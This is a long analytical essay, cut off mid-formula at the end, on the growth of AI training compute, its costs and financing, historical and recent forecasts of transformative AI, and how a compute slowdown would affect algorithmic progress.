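Longer training runs can't add to compute growth for many more years. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months rarely make economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and may finish with a better model at nearly the same time. On current trends, the largest runs will reach nine months around 2027. If the other factors kept growing at the same rates, compute growth would then fall from 4.2x a year to about 2.7x. To avoid that, developers would have to add chips faster.

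### An early warning about cost

Thompson and colleagues argued in 2020 that deep learning would soon become too expensive to improve by adding compute. Part of their case was theoretical:

1. Prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as many.
2. Deep learning works well when a network has more parameters than examples, so the network must also become four times as large.
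3. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it rises 16-fold.

Progress took more compute in practice. The study used data from 1,058 papers to relate the error of published models to their compute. On ImageNet, error fell as compute to the power of 0.11, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 130 to 15,000. These are correlations across models built by different people, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in performance.

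Few papers gave the number of operations, so the team also estimated compute from the number of processors, their speed and the training time. This is the basis of their best-known projections, which assume that algorithms and chip prices stay as they were:

| ImageNet error | Compute (FLOP) | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the best in 2020) | 10²³ | 1 million |
| 5% | 10²⁸ | 100 billion |
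| 1% | 10³⁷ | 10²⁰ |

A different formula fitted the data about equally well and gave a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars for an error of 5%. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They used the projections to show how much more efficient the technology had to become.

Even without the second formula, the projections depend heavily on how compute is estimated. The 100,000-fold increase in compute needed for 5% error comes from the processor-based estimate, in which compute rises with about the 14th power of performance. The direct count of operations found that compute rises with the 9th power, which implies an increase of only about 1,800-fold and a cost of about $2 billion.

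The $100 billion figure also depends on assuming fixed algorithms and prices. The team itself estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth ten times more compute. Six years of that progress would cut the cost to $1 billion, and six years of improvement in chip price-performance would cut it further, to roughly $100 million. A large company could afford that, but this doesn't show that anyone has reached 5%, because the biggest budgets went to language models.

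Those budgets are a better test of the economic argument. Grok 4 used about 5,000 times the compute that Thompson and colleagues listed for the best ImageNet result of 2020. They were right that costs would rise almost as fast as compute if developers relied on more chips and longer runs. But they expected the expense to quickly become a serious constraint, and so far companies have been willing to pay.

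### Spending and data centres in late 2026

Most of the money comes from a few hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. FactSet (2026) expected capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $690 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. Analysts' average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the whole industry's spending close to $1 trillion a year.

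These totals are a poor measure of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs cloud services and the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI describes power use even within AI development as split about equally between training, experiments and inference.

Developers' own spending is more relevant. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about 4x a year, and OpenAI's about 3x.

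Data centres have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI measures their capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The record for a single site rose from 100,000 in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to reach 1.1 million that July, and described it in November as the world's largest AI data centre. The biggest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, which implies slower growth, doubling about every ten months. Companies may still announce larger sites, but they have little time to build them by then.

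If every chip in Colossus 2 worked on one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would use about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or seven times as much as Grok 4. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4 would have produced a run of 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Companies therefore have enough hardware to stay on the trend, but outsiders don't know whether they have stayed on it, because companies rarely disclose training compute. Epoch AI has had limited data on closed models since early 2025. Colossus 2 serves several companies, so its full capacity is probably not available for one run.

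### Could growth continue to 2030?

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030, given limits on power, chip manufacture, data and latency. According to The Decoder, Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would be technically feasible by then, with power and chip production the biggest obstacles. If training compute grew 4x a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach that size in late 2029.

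A nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation would need about 22 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it only doubles each year after that, the run would need about 7% of the stock at the end of 2029.

Power is harder to expand because new plants and grid connections take years to build. Colossus 2 draws about a gigawatt per million H100 equivalents. At that rate, the run would need about 22 gigawatts, or perhaps 7 if chips became 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year. OpenAI's total data centre capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the previous two years. A developer could spread the run over several sites, but the sites would have to exchange results over long distances.

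Data is a constraint because, under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text needed for training grows roughly with the square root of compute. A run with 400 times the compute of Grok 4's would need about 20 times as much text, and developers have already searched much of the web for training text.

Latency, the unavoidable delay in each calculation and exchange of results, limits how far extra chips can speed up training. Training adjusts the parameters in steps. Each step must finish before the next begins, and within a step the numbers must pass through the layers in order. More chips can process more text at each step, but beyond some point the extra text improves the adjustment very little. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that moving data between chips becomes a bottleneck above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that latency stops growth at about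 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run projected for 2030 is ten times the first threshold, so it would depend on a workaround, such as using much more text at each step without wasting it.

High-bandwidth memory also accounts for a growing share of the component cost of AI chips: 63% in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, up from 52% in early 2024. At that share, halving the cost of all the other components would lower the total by less than a fifth.

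For now, buyers want more chips than manufacturers can supply. Rental prices for GPUs rose about 30% in early 2026, so a developer who rented chips got less compute per dollar even though the chips had improved. Supply is still growing quickly. The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Borrowing and its limits

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of their operating cash flow. According to The Decoder, their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, which put spending on course to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the crossover in the second quarter. The companies remain very profitable, but they increasingly raise money from outside. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares.

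Younger companies can borrow too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

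Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for the next year or two, but the deal shows how much financing depends on suppliers that profit from the expansion and would lose money if it failed.

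### Why growth in spending must slow

The amount of compute a company can buy equals its spending multiplied by the compute it gets per dollar. Spending can outgrow revenue for a while if the company puts more of its budget into chips, outbids other users for them or borrows. But it can't put more than its whole budget into chips, and lenders expect repayment from later revenue. Once a company reaches those limits, its spending on compute can grow only as fast as its revenue.

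With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, different rates of spending growth would have these effects:

| If spending grows like | Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute bought per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash flow | 1.23x | 1.7x |
| Hyperscalers' recent capital spending | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| The rate needed for 4x compute growth | 2.9x | 4x |

The middle row is close to what has happened. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

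The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% after five years. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's total.

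For the total to grow 4x a year instead, capital spending would have to rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to about $23 trillion in 2030. The first figure is almost 1% of the world's current yearly output, and the second is more than a fifth. The world could afford that only if economic growth accelerated greatly, presumably because of AI itself.

Rising revenue may postpone the slowdown. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, far faster than its spending on compute. Epoch AI cautions that such growth rates often fall as companies get larger. But compute would keep growing even if spending didn't. With a flat budget, a buyer would still get about 1.4 times as much new computing power each year as the year before, and most of the older chips would stay in use.

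## How have forecasters used compute to predict AI progress?

Most forecasters who rely on compute estimate how much of it human-level AI would need, then calculate when someone could afford that much. Early versions of this method were based mainly on the price of hardware. Later versions added spending and algorithms. The best known, from 2020, came close on prices and spending but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

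### Matching the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent thirty years estimating when computers would match the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because its job is simple and robot vision programs do something similar:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
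2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴.

He expected machines this fast to become cheap, at around $1,000, in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he described how his forecasts had changed:

| Date of estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Expected arrival |
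|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's date moved later mostly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine. If "a few billion" means $3 billion, the 1974 version needed about 330 operations per second per dollar, and the last version needed 10¹¹, or 300 million times as many. In 1974 Moravec thought transistor costs fell 100-fold every decade. At that rate, a 300-million-fold improvement takes 42 years, nearly the whole delay.

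In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) estimated the human brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He also expected Moore's Law to end by 2019, but thought that another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, would take over, as integrated circuits had taken over from separate transistors. In his data, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001, and he assumed that this acceleration would continue.

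Kurzweil's formula, which he reprinted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), has computing per dollar growing about 2.1x a year by 2023, but AI chips achieved only about 1.4x. Epoch AI assumed in a 2023 forecast that a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations over the life of a chip. If a chip lasts three years, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹² operations a second, less than 1/2,000 of what Kurzweil predicted. Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. His target is about 24 times higher than the 4 × 10¹² operations a second that $1,000 bought in 2023, so chips that double in price-performance every two years would reach it around 2032.

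Neither man thought hardware alone would be enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from scanning and copying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument in his 2005 book, points out that he never compared the pace of this work with that of hardware. He therefore had little basis for expecting both to be ready by 2029, when he thought a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing like a human. Developers of today's language models trained them on text and did not need a map of the brain.

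These forecasts mainly estimated the compute needed to run a mind, but training one turned out to take more compute. Moravec partly foresaw this, suggesting that factories might train robots on computers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results. Such a computer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, roughly a sixth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

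### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argued more generally in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of a subject. With a fixed amount of computing power, a researcher can improve a program by building in such knowledge. But computers become much more powerful over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and search and learning methods, which can use the extra power, then overtake the hand-built system.

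Sutton's examples include chess, where programs based on massive search beat those based on human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that encoded facts about words and the vocal tract. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is similar, since it seems to grow with compute. On this view, architecture still matters, but the best designs are those that keep improving with scale. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still contain some built-in structure, such as convolution.

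The essay is weaker in explaining this pattern, which it attributes to Moore's Law, or more broadly to the falling cost of computation. But since about 2010, most of the growth in training compute has come from larger budgets. General methods have therefore gained their advantage much faster than cheaper chips alone would have allowed, and would gain it more slowly if budgets stopped growing.

### Biological anchors

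In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her model combines hardware, spending and algorithms to compare the compute that training such a system would require with the compute that someone could buy.

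For the requirement, Cotra mainly used this formula:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain, because the architectures of 2020 seemed less refined than the brain. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. She estimated the number of parameters from the usual ratio of operations to parameters in large networks, which gave about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of connections in the brain.

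H is the horizon, or roughly how long the model must act before its performance can be judged. A next-word prediction can be scored almost at once, while the results of running a company might take years to appear. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Suppose the model needs 10¹⁵ examples, or about three per parameter. With a horizon of one second, training takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 1 second × 10¹⁵ examples = 10³¹ FLOP. With a horizon of 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, it takes 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's medians for short to long horizons cover the same range.

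Other anchors used the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, the information in the human genome, and the computation performed by nervous systems throughout evolution. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low, which produced a probability distribution for the compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

To estimate what someone could afford, she projected three trends, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises:

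- Compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a total gain of a million-fold by 2100.
- Spending on the largest training run rises from about $1 million to as much as 1% of the GDP of the largest country.
- Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a total gain of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

Cotra thought a hardware gain of about 144-fold over 20 years was plausible even if transistors no longer shrank at the old pace. This estimate multiplied a 3-fold gain from better transistors, a 6-fold gain from chips designed for deep learning and an 8-fold gain from cheaper production. Slower progress would itself contribute to cheaper production, because a manufacturer that keeps a design for longer can spread its research costs over more chips.

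### One forecast year

A simplified forecast for 2040 shows how the pieces fit together. Assume that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that someone will spend $100 billion on a single training run in 2040. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it doubles eight times by then and rises 256-fold. If better algorithms halve the requirement at the same pace, each operation becomes worth 256 of the operations of 2020. The effective compute of the run is then

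10¹⁷ × 256 × 10¹¹ × 256 = 6.6 × 10³² FLOP

The next step is to find the probability that this is enough. Cotra's distribution has a more complicated shape, but suppose that every power of ten between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ is equally likely. The run has covered 1.8 of the seven powers of ten, which gives a 26% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2040. Changing one rate at a time gives these results:

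| Assumption changed | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute (FLOP) | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 | 6.6 × 10³² | 26% |
| Compute per dollar doubles every 2 years | 1,024 | 256 | 2.6 × 10³³ | 35% |
| Compute per dollar stops improving in 2030 | 16 | 256 | 4.1 × 10³¹ | 9% |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months | 256 | 32,768 | 8.4 × 10³⁴ | 56% |
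| Algorithms improve 3x a year, up to 100,000-fold | 256 | 100,000 | 2.6 × 10³⁵ | 63% |

A tenfold increase adds 14 percentage points whether it comes from chips, money or algorithms. The algorithmic rate makes the biggest difference here because plausible estimates of it differ most. In the last row, the algorithms reach their cap before 2031, so the result depends on the cap, and forecasters have even less evidence for the cap than for the rate. Without the cap, effective compute would pass even the highest requirement well before 2040.

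### What the model got wrong

Cotra's published median forecast was around 2053, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the error using John Crox's comparison of assumptions by Cotra and a later forecaster with figures from Epoch AI. Both forecasters had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, while Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7x. They were close on spending and chip prices but left out the increasing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3x a year when the measured rate was 3.0x. That error accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

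Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet result, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a benchmark such as ImageNet, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. That adjustment explains about a third of her error on algorithms. The rest comes from the gap between the ImageNet rate, about 1.7x a year, and the 3.0x measured for language models.

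The review attributes this remaining gap to ImageNet's easy target, saying that estimates of progress vary tenfold with task difficulty. That explanation is doubtful, because Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of under eight months even at roughly AlexNet's accuracy. Better data is a likelier cause, because it raises the language-model figure but not the ImageNet one.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into the later forecaster's model, the median forecast moved to 2030. The review takes this as support for the general method because the new date matches current expectations, but those expectations could be wrong. The estimates of the compute required are also unconfirmed, because nobody has trained a transformative model.

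Faster growth makes those estimates less important. If compute grows 3.6x a year, the gap between meeting a requirement of 10³¹ and meeting one of 10³⁸ is 12.6 years, but at 10.7x a year it is only 6.8. If growth slows before AI reaches the requirement, the choice of anchor will matter more again.

Critics noticed some of these weaknesses early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's Law would continue, and that its algorithm forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted faster algorithmic progress and objected that using single values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress made the model's forecast too confident. Cotra let readers change these values, but her published distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early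 as today's typical forecast.

### Could a new paradigm void the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in 2021, arguing that a brain tells us little about how much computation an artificial mind needs because the two may work in entirely different ways. A new paradigm could therefore make any requirement based on current methods irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. Multiplying the effort put into the methods of 1900 by some fixed factor would not have closed that gap.

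Cotra's model already includes a term for better algorithms. It starts with the compute required using 2020 methods and lowers that requirement every year. A new method that needs a thousandth of the compute can count as about ten halvings of the requirement. Separately from this steady improvement, Cotra also considered breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible.

This reply shows that the model can account for a new paradigm after it arrives, but not that it can predict one. Assuming that the compute required halves smoothly every few years rules out a sudden million-fold gain, as does capping the gain at 100,000-fold. A multiplier also can't describe the gain if no amount of compute would have let the old method do the task. The Transformer is an intermediate case. It may need less than a thousandth of the compute an LSTM needs at large scale, but small experiments show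 less than a tenfold gain, so a forecaster who had measured the gain early would have underestimated it.

So far, the evidence has favored Cotra's view over Yudkowsky's on this point. The review finds no new paradigm since 2020 that disrupted the relation between compute and performance. The closest candidate was the models introduced in 2024 that use extra computation to reason before they answer, but according to the review, this change was too small to support Yudkowsky's argument.

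Yudkowsky's second reason for expecting earlier dates has held up better than his first. He thought that if deep learning could not produce human-level AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find another method first, so either way it would arrive before Cotra's median date. Most forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, but because deep learning progressed quickly, not because another method replaced it.

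### Making algorithms depend on research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve simply because time passes. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model instead made their improvement depend on research effort. Brundage had suggested a similar approach in 2015, measuring the human effort behind new algorithms, for instance in quality-adjusted research years.

Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, added AI's own contribution to that effort. Larger training runs produce more capable AI, which takes over some of the tasks in chip and algorithm research. That research makes the next systems more capable, so they take over more tasks. AI also makes the economy grow faster, which pays for more chips. According to the 2026 review, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

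The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in the same year, also assumed steady algorithmic progress but didn't base its estimate on the brain. It estimates the compute a language model would need to write text that a human judge can't tell from an expert's. The model's loss above the minimum possible value measures how far its predictions differ from a perfect predictor's. This difference is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, so the judge must read more to become confident when the loss is lower.

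Epoch AI based the length of text on scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens. A human judge may need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so to fool a human for a whole paper, a model has to fool an ideal judge for about 106 tokens. If the ideal judge requires odds of nine to one, which takes 2.2 units of evidence on a natural log scale, the part of the loss above the floor can be at most about 0.02 per token. In the Chinchilla formula, this excess loss is 0.31 at 10²³ FLOP and falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.154, so reaching 0.02 takes roughly 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

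Epoch AI's estimate is close to the bottom of Cotra's range, although its method doesn't draw on biology. Epoch AI treats the estimate as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating its written results. The factor of 53 comes from an internal poll, and Epoch AI says it may be the most subjective number in the model.

The Direct Approach bases its forecast of algorithmic progress on Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for image recognition, about 2.5x a year, then adjusts it for other kinds of AI and adds a cap. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57% chance that it arrives by 2030 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084. Epoch AI said these figures were extrapolations of trends, not its overall view.

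In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, a model of the whole economy in which effective compute determines how many tasks AI can automate, and automation raises output. Investors choose how much of that output to put into chips and into research on hardware and software. Algorithms improve with research spending, but each further improvement costs more. GATE calculates how much investment would be worthwhile given the expected returns, whereas the Direct Approach assumes a trend in investment.

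The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, relied more on what AI systems can already do. Its first forecast mainly extrapolated the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the team guessed that AI would seriously accelerate its own development once it could handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months.

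The group published a new version in December 2025 and continued to update it in 2026. It relates the time horizon to effective compute. In this model, algorithms improve through research effort, which combines the work of people and AI with the compute available for experiments. A shortage of chips therefore limits the size of training runs and also slows the search for better algorithms.

The group's forecasters don't assume that recent growth will continue. In 2025, one of them predicted that training compute would grow 4.5x a year until 2027, and that growth would then slow to 1.55x a year by 2031 as companies reached the limits of what they could invest. The slower rate is only a little more than better chips would provide on a constant budget. The same forecaster expected growth in research staff to fall from 50% a year to 10%.

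The models therefore give different answers about what would happen to algorithms if compute stopped growing:

| Model | What improves algorithms | Effect if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Time, up to a cap | None |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Time, up to a cap | None |
| Davidson, 2023 | Research by people and AI | Slower progress, because less AI could do research |
| GATE, 2025 | Research spending | Depends on how much investors still put into research |
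| AI Futures, December 2025 | Research by people and AI, and experiments | Slower progress, because of less AI research and fewer experiments |

All five treat effective compute as training compute multiplied by a single efficiency factor. Evidence that some efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run suggests this is too simple. If so, slower growth in compute would also reduce the measured rate of algorithmic progress, even with the same researchers and ideas.

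### Forecasts of a slowdown

In the most restrictive scenario in Sarah Constantin's 2023 Asterisk article, memory bandwidth limited the growth of training compute. She calculated that a six-month training run spent about two and a half months moving data to and from memory, and assumed that developers would let this time double at most. If memory bandwidth continued to grow 30-fold every 20 years, training compute could grow by no more than 3x by 2030 and 17x by 2040. These limits equal the expected growth in bandwidth over seven and seventeen years. Constantin wrote that GPT-5 would arrive in 2040 in this scenario.

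She gave two much higher figures for 2030, 128x based on the growth in chip speed and 631x based on the recent trend in training compute. The 128x figure implies that chip speed doubles every year, but the same article gives a doubling time of roughly two years, which would yield only about 11x. If engineers could ease the memory problem at least tenfold, she thought compute might grow 100-fold to 1,000-fold by 2030 and perhaps 100,000-fold by 2040.

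The restrictive scenario proved wrong within about two years. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, more than the scenario's limit for 2040. This implies growth of about 4x a year, faster even than the 2.5x used for Constantin's highest figure. OpenAI also released GPT-5 in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it used about 10²⁶ FLOP, only five times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 had used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. No model with a public estimate has yet exceeded GPT-4's compute by a similar factor.

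The premise about memory speed was sound, since memory bandwidth still grows much more slowly than arithmetic speed. But it didn't limit the size of training runs as suggested, because developers can combine the bandwidth of many chips. Constantin mentioned several ways around the limit and presented the 2040 date as only one possibility. Her broader claim that progress could continue through better algorithms and specialised models if scaling stopped remains untested, because scaling hasn't stopped.

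In a 2023 series on diminishing returns in machine learning, Brian Chau predicted that gains from hardware, architecture and data would all stall within ten years, if they hadn't already. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 below 5%. He thought past hardware gains came mainly from chips and software that perform many calculations at once, and that Moore's Law contributed little.

Some of those gains can happen only once. Programs written for general-purpose processors waste much of a chip's capacity, and engineers had removed most of this waste by writing code specifically for neural networks. A better engineer might still improve that code, but by much less. Further growth would have to come from more chips, so money would replace engineering talent as the main constraint. Chau cited an estimate that a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train,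 and one with 10 trillion about $30 billion.

His hardware forecast has done badly so far, because AI chips have kept improving in performance per dollar. He was right that the cost of training would rise steeply, but companies have paid it. Trained on 20 tokens per parameter, his trillion-parameter model would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about four times that. The 10-trillion-parameter model would need 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than three times what the largest data centre could deliver in 90 days. Developers have also avoided some of the expense by using mixtures of experts.

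The architecture forecast has more support, since few changes to the Transformer apart from mixture of experts have helped much. The evidence on data is mixed. Better data brought large gains in small experiments, but those gains may be hard to repeat.

Chau also wrote in 2023 that AI progress in general was slowing or close to slowing. METR's time horizon, the main measure of progress that the 2026 review cites, began to grow faster around 2024. His low probability for human-level AI by 2043 and his ten-year limit, which runs until 2033, could still prove reasonable. But a forecaster who reaches the same conclusion today needs a different argument, because spending and chip performance kept rising after Chau expected them to become constraints.

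## What happens to AI progress if compute growth slows?

AI would probably keep improving if training compute grew more slowly, but at a slower pace. How much slower depends on whether algorithms can improve without more compute. If better algorithms require larger training runs or more experiments, slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too.

### One slowdown, two models

Suppose training compute has been growing 4x a year and efficiency 3x a year, so effective compute has been growing 12x a year. If growth in training compute then slows to 2x a year, training compute will double once a year instead of twice.

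In the first model, algorithms improve independently of compute, as in Cotra's forecast. Efficiency still grows 3x a year, so effective compute grows 6x. In the second model, the rate at which efficiency doubles is proportional to the rate at which compute doubles. When compute doubles half as often, efficiency does too, so efficiency grows only 1.7x a year (the square root of 3) and effective compute grows 3.5x.

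| Growth in training compute per year | Effective compute per year, independent algorithms | Years to gain 1,000-fold | Effective compute per year, dependent algorithms | Years to gain 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12x | 2.8 | 12x | 2.8 |
| 2x | 6x | 3.9 | 3.5x | 5.6 |
| 1.4x | 4.2x | 4.8 | 1.8x | 11.5 |
| None | 3x | 6.3 | None | Never |

The 1.4x row shows roughly the compute growth that better chips would provide if budgets stopped growing. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take about five years in the first model and more than eleven in the second.

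Algorithms could depend on compute because some designs help only in large training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the extreme case with two formulas, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

usual assumption: capability = A × T

extreme scale dependence: capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, either formula gives 10,000. If researchers then make the algorithms ten times better while compute stays fixed, the first formula gives 100,000, but the second still gives 10,000 because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Once compute also rises tenfold, both give 1,000,000.

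The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues fall between these extremes. They imply that efficiency grew about 2.1x a year for developers whose training runs kept growing and about 1.35x a year at a small fixed budget, where it doubled about 40% as often.

A compute slowdown may slow AI progress less than that record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because runs were getting larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as university groups already do.

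### How much compute does research need?

Progress in algorithms also depends on compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute this testing took for 36 innovations used in pretraining two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

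Many of the experiments used little compute. All the training runs for the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, less than a millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and didn't require training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed chips with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

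Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half if each had been limited to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The conclusion is less reassuring for leading developers than it sounds. The estimates cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. The estimates also exclude closed models and everything that happens after pretraining.

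Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. The Transformer would have fallen within either of Barnett's limits, but most of its measured advantage over the LSTM appears only in large runs. An idea that takes little compute to discover can therefore still need a great deal of it to provide most of its benefit.

The compute used to develop new ideas has also grown, by about 2.5x a year if we exclude innovations that needed almost none. That is faster than chips became cheaper. At that rate, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP. Some of this growth probably came from researchers using whatever chips they had, so it doesn't show that the experiments had to be so large. As Barnett notes, researchers with less compute would run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

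### A forecast of delays

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what the second model would mean for METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve only through experiments:

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

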